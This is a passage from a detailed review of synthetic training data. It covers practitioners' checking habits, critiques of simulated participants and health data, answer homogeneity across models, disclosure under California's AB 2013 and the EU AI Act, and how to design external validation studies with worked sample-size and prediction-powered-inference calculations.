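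Practitioners found the generators harder to control than they had hoped. One team wanted test prompts covering many social and cultural identities, but all the responses were about tacos because a single example mentioning Mexican food had slipped into the instructions. Another practitioner said that text generated in the voice of a marginalised group "almost feels like a caricature of that group", because models are trained mostly on text about such groups rather than by them.

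Practitioners usually checked synthetic data by scrolling through some of the output to see whether it made sense. One did this every few weeks. Another team relied on the generator's own confidence score, although the practitioner who described this admitted it was circular. A few ran small studies with doctors or other experts, or first trained a model on a small synthetic dataset to see how the data affected it.

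Reading a random sample catches common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If one item in 100 is bad, someone who reads 100 random items has a 37 percent chance of seeing no bad ones. Missing content is even harder to notice. For example, a dataset with no Black women can look diverse until someone counts how many people from each group it includes.

Interviews are good evidence of what people do and why, but weaker evidence of how well it works. Kapania and colleagues didn't examine the practitioners' data, and the people they interviewed disagreed on basic questions. Some thought synthetic data was fine for training but too risky for testing, while others thought the reverse. The generators they described, such as GPT-4, are out of date, but the pressure to skip checks may have outlasted them because it came from deadlines.

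Published research has a similar gap. In *Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data*, Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues analysed 52 papers in which researchers generated text. People evaluated the results in 32 of these papers, but 17 of those 32 gave no basic details about who the evaluators were. In one paper, the researchers based synthetic counselling transcripts on 30 hours of YouTube videos without considering whether the sessions were authentic.

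Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also say that none of the 52 papers substantively documented the generation process. This is a strict judgement, because they included only papers with a section explaining that process.

### Replacing participants

In *Cheap science, real harm*, Birhane objects to any use of synthetic data in place of human participants. Supporters say this can make research more diverse, but Birhane argues that the claim lacks evidence, makes little sense and damages knowledge.

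The argument starts from the principle that people are too complex and changeable for any model to capture fully, and that whoever builds the model decides what to leave out. Builders may never notice that a model that suits them fits other people badly. This is true, but it applies equally to a questionnaire that real people fill in. Birhane accepts that models are useful when their builders are modest about them, so the principle alone can't rule out simulated participants.

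Birhane cites a study comparing 2,200 human-written college application essays with GPT-4's, which found that the model reduced creative variety. In another study, language models portrayed African, Asian and Hispanic Americans as more alike than White Americans. An audit of nearly 4,000 public datasets found that they came mostly from the United States, China and Western Europe, with little or nothing from Africa and South America.

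These studies give strong reason not to assume that a language model can stand in for anyone. But they tested particular models, and training on real conversations can improve a simulator, as it did in the ChatBench experiment. Birhane cites Whitney and Norman on diversity-washing, so the two papers are not independent evidence of it.

One of Birhane's examples suggests a better reason to keep human participants. Researchers at the United Nations University proposed using language models to simulate refugees in Chad and eastern Sudan, so that aid workers could collect information quickly in dangerous places. Even an unbiased simulated refugee couldn't report that a camp's well ran dry last week, or object that the survey covered the wrong topics. A better generator wouldn't solve this, because the information would still have to come from someone in the camp.

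### Misplaced trust in health data

In *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025) warn about "synthetic trust" in models trained on generated tables of patient records. They define it as unwarranted confidence that arises when people assume the generated data preserves the medical validity and diversity of real patients. Their example is a researcher who generates 1,000 records from only ten Native American patients.

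The statistical part of this argument is sound. If three of the ten patients have diabetes, the estimated rate is 30 percent, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A researcher who treats the generated records as 1,000 patients would calculate a standard error of about 1.4 points, a tenth of the correct value. A researcher could make the same mistake with thousands of faces generated from 30 scans.

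The psychological part of Koul and colleagues' argument, that synthetic data can make people more confident, is a conjecture. They cite known biases, such as the tendency to accept automated results or expected findings, but they report no experiment showing this effect, and their example is invented. Still, the conjecture is plausible and would be easy to test.

They also suggest limits for deciding when to trust synthetic data. For example, the synthetic data should differ from the real data by at most 10 percent, and the share of ill patients that a model detects should fall by at most 5 percent in under-represented groups. They don't explain how they chose these numbers, and the second limit is hard to apply to very small groups, where it matters most. In a group of ten patients, one missed diagnosis lowers the detection rate by at least ten points.

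Koul and colleagues see clear advantages to synthetic data when privacy rules prevent hospitals from sharing records, and they accept that carefully chosen synthetic examples can fill gaps in a real dataset. But they warn that records generated from a very small group can copy rare combinations of traits and so expose the people in that group.

### Tests that would be unethical on people

Synthetic data can also represent situations that are too rare or too dangerous to test on real people. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data to test four language models as therapists for people with post-traumatic stress disorder. They studied prolonged exposure, a treatment in which a patient describes a traumatic memory in detail while the therapist keeps them engaged with it. This teaches the patient that the distress is bearable.

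Unproven chatbots should not be tested on traumatized patients, and privacy rules make most real transcripts unavailable, so the researchers used 250 moments from synthetic therapy sessions that covered 20 kinds of trauma.

The models nearly always acknowledged the patient's distress, but they often interrupted the treatment with reassurance or breathing exercises. In one scenario, a patient recalled being held hostage and hearing sirens. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite responded as if this were happening now and told the patient to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene. The team found 49 cases in which this model treated a memory as a present emergency.

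The test is arguably circular, because language models generated the sessions, wrote the reference responses and judged the results. The three judges agreed only weakly on whether a response was therapeutically appropriate (0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). For three of the four models, the average appropriateness score fell to between 0.22 and 0.33 in the most dangerous scenarios, though there were only six.

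Suhas and colleagues reply that clinical experts validated the sessions, and that treatment manuals, not the generator, determine what a therapist should do. They compare their test to trying a drug on cells before giving it to people. But members of the team had earlier compared real and generated sessions and found them about equally readable, with significant differences in how therapists monitored distress. Monitoring distress is part of the treatment that the models are supposed to follow, so this difference is more of a weakness, though Suhas and colleagues call it useful.

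Even so, the failures are convincing. Any reader can see the hostage advice is wrong, and there is little reason to think a real patient's words would have prevented it. A good score would be weaker evidence, because real patients may behave in ways the generated ones don't. The team accepts this and treats synthetic tests as something a system must pass before clinical trials, not a replacement for them.

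### Narrower answers across models

Some researchers worry that people who rely on language models will all read similar answers, and that training on model output will make this worse. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests each and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They compared the answers' embeddings to measure how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

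These figures look less dramatic with a fairer comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1. Two answers to the same request are bound to be more alike, since they share a topic and usually a format.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so similarity between answers with different ideas accounts for only part of the effect.

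Neither study includes a human comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers mentioned a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The team tried to collect human answers to three prompts but dropped the results because it suspected that language models had written most of them.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) examined the claims that models make on 155 topics and found that these had generally become more varied over time. On country-specific topics, the models reflected knowledge in English more than knowledge in the local language. The findings on variety are compatible, since variety can be low and still be rising.

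None of these studies isolates synthetic data as the cause, because they all measure the output of finished models. Jiang and colleagues mention contamination from synthetic data and shared data sources as possible explanations, but leave the causal question to others. The radiology experiment by He and colleagues did show that training on model output can remove variety, but only when no new real reports were added.

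A better test would use pairs of models that differ only in their training data, like those Niklaus and colleagues trained. Researchers could ask both models in a pair the same open-ended questions and record how often each gives its most common answer. They would need to try several wordings. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for "startling, unexpected imagery" cut the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify from 48 to about 35 percent, although the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

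### From cases to rates

A single case can show that a problem occurs and how it arises, for example through a missing option in a generator or a deadline that leaves no time for checks, but not how common it is. Whitney and Norman wrote about their datasets because something had gone wrong, and Kapania and colleagues could interview only people who were willing to talk. As with the training experiments, researchers would need a random sample of projects, and something to measure in each, to estimate how common a problem is.

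| Possible harm | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|
| A dataset only looks diverse | Number of real people behind each group's data, and the gap between error rates on real and generated cases |
| Developers bypass consent | Share of synthetic datasets whose developers can trace the source data and show that people agreed to its use |
| Generated text caricatures a group | Share of generated passages that members of the group judge false or stereotyped |
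| Manual checks miss errors | Share of deliberately planted errors that the usual check finds |
| Simulated participants replace real ones | Share of important findings from real interviews that simulated interviews miss |
| People trust a model too much | Fall in reviewers' confidence when they learn how many real patients the data came from |
| Models give narrower answers | Difference in the share of the most common answer between models trained with and without synthetic data |

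Developers could supply the number of real people and the consent records from their own files, if they kept them.

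## What developers disclose about synthetic data

Most of the records needed to answer these questions are in developers' own files. Whether a developer publishes them doesn't show how good its data is, but outsiders can't look for hidden problems in data they know nothing about. Spiesberger and colleagues could find test puzzles in Olmo 3's training data only because its developers had published the data.

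### What a researcher would need to know

To check a model for leaked test questions, inherited traits or missing groups, researchers would need six facts about its synthetic data:

- **The generating model**, including its version, because hidden traits seem to pass most reliably between models that started from the same weights.
- **The prompts**, because a prompt that adds a question to every page can raise scores on tests that ask questions in the same way.
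- **The source data**, meaning the real texts, images or people behind the generated items. Without it, Microsoft's 100,000 generated faces look like 100,000 people instead of 511.
- **The share of training tokens**, because the same rewritten pages that speed up learning in a mixture may not help when a model trains on nothing else.
- **The filters**, by name, because those that compare strings of words miss most reworded test questions.
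- **The overlap with tests**, measured by meaning as well as wording, to catch soft contamination.

### California's training data law

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data for any generative AI system they have released to Californians since January 2022, even a free one. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, lists twelve items that the summary must cover. The last, which a developer can answer in one word, is whether the system "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation in its development".

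OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* contains only one sentence about synthetic data: "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." The sentence covers the company's systems as a whole, so readers can't tell which models trained on synthetic data or how much of it they used.

Anthropic's statement is longer and addresses the items one by one. But Goodwin found that neither company identified a specific dataset and both disclosed synthetic data only as a general category. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston criticises Anthropic for giving the size of its training data as "billions of tokens", when Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Johnston still thinks Anthropic's statement may be the best among its peers.

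Inflection AI, a smaller developer, was slightly more specific. Its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists "synthetic distilled data" among the sources of the company's own datasets. Distillation usually means training on a stronger model's answers, but Inflection doesn't name the model in that description.

The law sets no penalties of its own. A legislative analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce it (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

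### xAI's challenge

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California on December 29, 2025, although it has also posted a statement of its own. The company argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak and is too vague. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win.

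The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals heard xAI's appeal on November 18. It had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. The duty to disclose remains in force, and even a ruling for xAI would leave the constitutional questions open because the appeal concerns only temporary relief.

xAI's trade secret claim depends on how much detail the law requires. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, argues that if California accepts statements as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would reveal anything valuable. The state's lawyers similarly argue that the law calls for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

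This is a good legal defence but awkward for researchers, because the law is easiest to defend when it requires the least disclosure. The synthetic data item is probably the easiest of the twelve to defend, since a rival seems unlikely to learn anything from a "yes".

### The European template

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

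According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. The level of detail the template requires reflects that purpose. Large providers must list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, but the template has no comparable requirement for synthetic data.

The template's section on synthetic data first requires the provider to state whether it, or someone acting on its behalf, created AI-generated data to train the model. If so, the provider must specify the type of data, such as text or images, and name any general-purpose models on the market that it used. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, it has to give only "information". The template doesn't require the prompts or source texts, or, as the blogger Maynard points out, the proportions. It has only broad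 size bands for each type of data, and the top band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens.

The synthetic data section doesn't cover data that somebody else generated for their own purposes. A developer that downloaded Hugging Face's rewritten pages would presumably report them as a public dataset. Machine-written pages from a web crawl would count as web data. A developer could therefore train on a great deal of synthetic text and still truthfully answer "no" in the synthetic data section.

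### What OpenAI and Google told Europe

OpenAI disclosed much more in Europe than in California. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company trained the model on synthetic text, images, video and audio. OpenAI generated this data with models "including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4" and with specialised internal and third-party models that it doesn't name. It used the specialised models where training data is scarce, such as for certain languages and tasks.

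OpenAI adds that these specialised models may generate examples for "safety, and evaluation". This leaves open whether the same models wrote both the training data and the tests. The company discloses no amounts, prompts or filters specific to the synthetic data.

Still, the names are useful because researchers can test GPT-5.5 for an odd habit and then look for it in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also states that Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, which makes it somewhat less likely to have picked up hidden traits from its generators.

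The data used to train the generators is harder to trace. OpenAI doesn't specify which version of GPT-5.6 it used. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker lists a summary for one version, Luna, but not for Sol or Terra.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Gemini 3 Pro and the later models based on it, seven of which it names. In it, Google states that it used "the externally available Gemini 3 family" to generate synthetic data. Traits pass most easily when a model generates training data for another model built from its weights. The summary doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro did this, but because one answer covers all the models, readers can't tell which model generated data for which.

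Google also writes that it "may use" internal models to generate training data, which doesn't tell readers whether it did.

### Grades for the published summaries

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed a way to grade these documents. They turned the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gave its contact details. An evaluator scored each check 0, 0.5 or 1, and more important items carried more weight. The checks for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness produced a transparency score, and those for accessibility and comprehension produced a usefulness score.

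In January 2026 the team found only five documents to grade, and none came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, xAI or OpenAI. One of the five, for Microsoft's Phi-4, resembled the template but wasn't labelled as a public summary. The table gives the scores for the part on synthetic and other data, then the overall grades.

| Model | Transparency of this part | Usefulness of this part | Overall grades |
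|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 100% | Not applicable | A, A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | 100% | Not applicable | B+, A |
| Bielik v3 | 100% | 100% | B+, C+ |
| SmolLM3 | 60% | 0% | B+, B+ |
| Phi-4 | 8.9% | 0% | D, F |

SmolLM3 lost marks because its summary left out the field for generators on the market and named them in the next field. The perfect scores also need careful interpretation. The team skipped checks that didn't apply, so a developer that used no synthetic data could get full marks by answering "no". A developer that answered "yes" could also get full marks without disclosing the prompts or the share of tokens, because the template doesn't ask for them.

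The overall percentages are less reliable than the scores for each part. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as an average over the parts, but a plain average of SmolLM3's published usefulness scores is about 70 percent, not the 86 percent they report. In addition, one person scored each summary and another checked the scores, which tests consistency less rigorously than having two people score independently.

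Many more summaries appeared around August 2, 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by August 7, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It gave most of them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness, and complained of vague wording, including about synthetic data.

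The tracker now includes 80 summaries. The summary for GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Gemini 3 Pro's has a C+ and a C, and Claude Fable 5.1's has a C and a D+. The only summary with an A+ for both covers two models from PleIAs, the company behind the SYNTH dataset, so a business that depends on synthetic data can get high grades for its disclosure.

The AI Accountability Lab also lists 46 models whose summaries it couldn't find. This count is preliminary, and some of those models may not legally need their own summary. Providers that break the rules risk fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The lab, citing the news outlet Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance but mentions no fines so far.

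### What the two laws leave out

Neither law requires most of the six facts.

| Fact | California's AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Generating model | Not required | Name if on the market, otherwise "information" |
| Prompts | Not required | Not required |
| Source data | Sources of training data in general | Sources of training data in general |
| Share of training tokens | Not required | Not required |
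| Filters | Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data | Measures on copyright opt-outs and illegal content |
| Overlap with tests | Not required | Not required |

Even where the laws cover source data, they don't require developers to identify which sources the generator used. Johnston makes a similar criticism of AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose when they first used each dataset, but not any benchmark-related material or the specific steps for filtering it out.

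Some developers publish more than either law requires. Arcee's technical report on Trinity Large gives the amount of synthetic text, and Hugging Face released its rewritten pages and the results for each prompt and generator.

### Trade secrets

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping some details of their training data secret. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. For synthetic data, the prompts may be more valuable than the sources, because anyone can crawl the web but finding a good rewriting prompt takes many experiments. A company such as DatologyAI, which generates training data for others, would give away much of its product by publishing its prompts.

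The competitive argument for secrecy is much weaker for overlap with tests. If a developer reported that 12 percent of a benchmark's questions had a close paraphrase in its training data, a rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model. Disclosing the share of synthetic tokens would reveal more, since it describes part of the training mix, but it would not show rivals how to generate the synthetic data.

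Developers could also give the sensitive facts only to a regulator. Sokhansanj notes that another California law, SB 53, lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish. This would protect the prompts, but independent researchers still couldn't examine them.

### Web text that a machine already wrote

Developers can't reliably say how much of their web data is synthetic. OpenAI's crawl for GPT-6 Astra ran from about March 2013 to May 2026, and web pages seldom come with a record of who or what wrote them. Many also combine human and synthetic text, as when a person edits a chatbot's draft.

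Detection software is of limited help. Johnston ran Anthropic's California statement through the detector Pangram, which classified the whole text as AI-generated. Pangram's makers claim that it wrongly flags only one in 10,000 human-written texts. But in Johnston's tests, AI-generated text sometimes went undetected after light editing.

Suppose such a detector flags 10 percent of a sample of web pages. If it catches half of all machine-written pages, about 20 percent of the sample is machine-written. If it catches a quarter, the share is about 40 percent. The developer could truthfully report "at least 10 percent", which is more useful than giving no figure.

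Despite this difficulty, developers should report on the text they generate themselves. They chose the model, wrote the prompts and paid for the computing, so they should be able to count the tokens.

### Disclosure that nobody checks

A published statement could also make matters worse if people trust it more than they should. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung make a version of this argument about privacy in *Position: Privacy Is a Claim, Not a Property of Synthetic Data* (2026). They argue that researchers and companies often treat generated records as private simply because they are generated, without testing what an attacker could learn from them about real people.

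Researchers examined papers from three leading conferences, including ICML and NeurIPS, in 2024 and 2025. Only a small minority of the 2025 ICML papers that used synthetic data backed up their privacy language with formal guarantees or simulated attacks. Almost all such papers at NeurIPS contained privacy language, which the researchers attribute largely to the conference's mandatory ethics and reproducibility statements. They also reviewed seven commercial tools and warn that common security certificates show that a company handles data securely, but not that its synthetic data is private. In their view, disclosure alone can't support a privacy claim, and claims should be specific enough for others to test.

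The NeurIPS result is the most relevant to training data laws, because a rule requiring statements produced statements, mostly without tests. But the paper doesn't examine training data summaries or measure whether such statements reassure readers. OpenAI's one sentence on synthetic data probably reassures nobody. The risk of false reassurance seems greater when a detailed summary gets a good grade, since Blankvoort and colleagues graded documents without inspecting the training data behind them, and a clear, complete but false summary could get an A.

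A developer could reduce this risk by letting an outside auditor search its training data for test questions and publish the result. The auditor might need only a sample of the largest datasets, as in the search of Olmo 3's training data.

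## How an external validation study would be designed

Even if an audit establishes that a benchmark's questions didn't leak into the training data, external validation is needed to learn how the model will do on cases from elsewhere. Clinical prediction offers a well-documented precedent for this.

### The precedent of the Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes electronic health record software, built a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. In Epic's studies at three sites, the model's AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.83.

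Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. Their 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reports an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three outside studies and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside results ranging from 0.47 to 0.83.

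Part of the fall may come from a change in how sepsis was defined. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. One of the researchers added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The hospital and the definition changed at the same time, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

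Epic has since replaced the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version, across 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. But many of the new model's alerts were false, and its accuracy still varied so much between institutions that the researchers advise each hospital to run its own test.

Epic used real patients' records, so this history is not evidence about synthetic data in particular. A developer who trains on synthetic patient records has the same problem, plus whatever errors the generator adds.

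### Two models and one target population

In a hypothetical study, a developer has 20,000 labelled X-rays for training a model to detect rib fractures and wants to know whether adding 20,000 synthetic ones would improve the model. The developer first has to define the target population precisely enough to sample from it, for example as "adults X-rayed after an injury at any of the country's 150 district hospitals next year" rather than "patients with chest injuries".

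The developer then trains one model with the generated images and one without, using the same amount of computation for each. If both models went through their data ten times, the one with the generated images would get twice as much training, which could produce a gain by itself. So the other model should go through its real images 20 times. It is also worth training a third model on real images with simple changes in brightness and contrast, because such changes accounted for nearly all of the improvement in Google's experiment with tissue slides.

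A single model of each kind isn't enough to judge a training recipe, because training involves chance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two compression methods that both use a small sample of text to set the compressed model's numbers. In five of eight comparisons, drawing a different sample changed which method scored higher. With five training runs of each kind, the developer could report how much the gain varies between runs.

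An independent team excludes any of the 150 hospitals that supplied data to the developer or the generator, then picks 20 of the rest at random and collects the test images from them. Every image was taken after the training cut-off of all the models involved, including the generator. Two radiologists label each image without seeing either model's answer.

### Measures fixed in advance

Before anyone runs the models on these images, the team publishes a plan that fixes the measures and the scoring rules. The choice of scoring rule can affect results more than the choice of model. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from one model's responses to the maths benchmark GSM8K, measured accuracy rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent.

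The plan specifies one main measure, here the share of images classified correctly, and the smallest gain that would matter to a hospital. It also lists the subgroups. Kutzner and colleagues recommend choosing subgroups based on the decision at stake rather than the data, and reporting the worst group's result next to the average. For the X-rays, the patient's age and the make of the machine would be sensible choices. With ten subgroups and the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 percent if the tests are independent, so the plan also has to set a stricter threshold for subgroups.

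A validation study needs a rule for small groups. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, labels any group with fewer than 25 pairs of test items "insufficient sample". Its analysis program applies the label automatically, so nobody can decide otherwise after seeing the results. During planning, the designers also calculated that 30 pairs of items on refusals would reveal only flagrant one-sidedness, so they raised the number to 50.

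The last item in the plan is a control benchmark, such as a public collection of labelled chest X-rays from another country, to see whether a gain extends beyond the district hospitals.

### How many cases the study needs

Both models classify the same images, so the comparison is paired. McNemar's test, the standard test for such comparisons, uses only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest give no information about which model is better. *TRIAGE*, a recent guide to reporting and assessing clinical AI, notes that researchers often prefer the test's mid-p variant for small and moderate samples.

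Suppose the models differ in correctness on 15 percent of images. The generated data corrects the model's answer on 9 percent and spoils it on 6 percent, for a gain of 3 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of cases. For answers that are simply right or wrong, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

Here d is the share of cases on which the models differ and g is the gain to detect. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so if the models were equally good, the study would wrongly report a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so if the true gain were g, the study would detect it four times in five. The term d − g² is the variance of the difference between the models on a single case. With d = 0.15 and g = 0.03,

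n = 7.85 × (0.15 − 0.0009) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,300

The answer depends heavily on d, the share of items on which two models differ. In Singh's 1,707 comparisons of compressed language models with their originals, the median share was 12 percent, and the middle half ranged from 6.4 to 22.5 percent.

| Share of cases on which the models differ | Cases needed to detect a 3-point gain |
|---|---|
| 6.4% | 550 |
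| 12% | 1,040 |
| 15% | 1,300 |
| 22.5% | 1,950 |
| 30% | 2,610 |

Two separately trained models probably disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy, so 15 percent may be too low. A pilot with a couple of hundred images would give a rough estimate. The size of the gain affects the number of cases needed even more, since detecting a gain of 1.5 points instead of 3 takes about 5,200 cases.

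The same arithmetic helps in interpreting other people's results. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) treats a 3.0-point gain from one system change as more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another. Both gains were measured on the same number of questions, but the first change altered far fewer answers.

If patients over 80 make up a tenth of cases, detecting a 3-point change among them requires 1,300 of them, again assuming the models differ on 15 percent. A purely random sample would need 13,000 patients to include that many. The team could instead draw 1,300 patients at random, of whom about 130 would be over 80, and then collect 1,170 more from that age group, for a total of 2,470. They would give each patient over 80 less weight in the overall score, so that the group still counts for a tenth.

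With only the original 130, the study could reliably detect a change of about 9 points, which is enough to catch a ten-point fall like the one for rare cases in the earlier worked example, but not a five-point fall. Many tests are much less sensitive. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has about 26 items per language in its main comparison. It reports that if two systems differed on a quarter of those items, the gap between them would have to be 34 points to be reliably detected at the 1 percent significance level, so it doesn't rank systems by language.

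These numbers are minimums, because the formula assumes independent cases, and X-rays from one hospital come from the same machines and staff. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one that assumes independence. With triple the standard error, a test needs nine times as many questions for the same precision. For the X-ray study, adding hospitals would help more than adding images from the same hospitals.

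A claim that the generated data does no harm needs a different test. If the study finds no significant fall among patients over 80, it may have too few of them to detect one. The team must state a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and show that the difference is smaller. Singh calculates that this takes 1,855 cases if the models differ on 12 percent of them and are truly equally accurate. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and found that none had stated a margin in advance.

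The team should also report how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

### Correcting simulated results with a few real ones

Some real cases cost much more than an X-ray. To test a customer-service agent properly, a developer has to pay people to talk to it, while simulated users cost almost nothing. Prediction-powered inference combines results from real and simulated users. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for researchers who have many machine predictions and a few trusted measurements.

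In an invented example, simulated users try 5,000 tasks and complete 70 percent of them. The developer picks 200 of the tasks at random and has people try those too. On these 200, simulated users complete 66 percent and people complete 52 percent. The simulated success rate is therefore about 14 points too high, and the corrected estimate of people's success rate on all 5,000 tasks is 70 − (66 − 52) = 56 percent.

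In general, if f is the simulated result for a task and Y the real one, the estimate is

(average of f over all N tasks) − (average of f − Y over the n checked tasks)

The 200 sampled tasks happened to be slightly harder than the rest, since simulated users also did four points worse on them. The estimate corrects for this, so it is higher than the people's own average of 52 percent.

Treating the simulated users as people would be much worse. Pooling all 5,200 results gives a precise but wrong success rate of 69 percent, with a margin of error of just over one point. Kulynych and colleagues warn that standard methods generally give invalid confidence intervals when applied to mixed data in this way.

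The 95 percent interval for the corrected estimate is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N)

The first term is usually the larger one because n is small, so the method helps only if simulated and real results agree task by task. If they differ on 20 percent of the checked tasks, the margin of error is about 6.0 points, compared with 6.9 for the 200 people alone. If they differ on 30 percent, it is 7.4 points, so the developer would get a more precise estimate from the 200 people alone.

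Later versions of the method reduce this risk by giving poor predictions less weight. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many real results the combination is worth:

n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

ρ is the correlation between machine and human results. With ρ² = 0.4, the minimum Arawjo recommends, combining the 200 human results with the machine results is as informative as having about 325 human results alone. Simulating millions more tasks would raise that only to 333. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human results per condition and advises against using the machine results at all if ρ² is below 0.2.

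In Arawjo's best demonstration, six language models graded 860 real essays on four topics by students learning English. Their average grades agreed "substantially" with those of trained raters. A standard test on the machine grades showed a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the raters' grades for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). Arawjo then used 30 human-rated essays per topic to correct the machine grades, and repeated this with 300 random selections of essays. The corrected analysis produced a false finding in 3.7 percent of the selections, the same rate as an analysis of the human grades alone.

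The correction assumes that the checked tasks are a random sample of all the tasks, or at least come from the same population. The developer must also finish adjusting the simulator before looking at the 200 real results, because a simulator tuned to those tasks will look more accurate than it is. Finally, the participants must resemble the real customers, since the method can only correct the simulator towards whoever took part.

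The 14-point correction also applies only to the average over this mix of tasks. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which simulated users made an agent look worse than it was on difficult tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. To get a figure for difficult tasks, a developer would need a random sample of people's results on those tasks.

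Kulynych and colleagues set out further limits. The method has guarantees for averages, quantiles and some regressions, but not for every analysis. Most such methods apply to partly imputed data, in which a machine fills in missing values for real cases. Research on fully synthetic cases has only recently begun. Adding synthetic results isn't guaranteed to make an estimate more accurate, and researchers can't check directly whether it has, because the true value is unknown.

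Simulated survey respondents are a hard case. Arawjo points out that if a simulated respondent isn't based on a real person, its answers can't track differences between people, so correcting simulated answers with human ones gains nothing over using the human answers alone. Basing each simulated respondent on a real participant's profile might help. Kutzner and colleagues cite a study in which simulated surveys alone had a bias of 24 to 86 percent, and correcting them with a small human sample brought it below 5 percent.

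### Separate reports on realism, harm and disclosure

The team would report on three matters separately from the gain.

| Report | What the X-ray team would publish |
|---|---|
| Realism | How well the generated images match real ones in the features that matter for fractures, with the known weaknesses of each measure |
| Harm | Missed fractures and false alarms in every planned subgroup, including groups too small to judge |
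| Disclosure | The six facts about the synthetic data, who ran the study and who paid for it |

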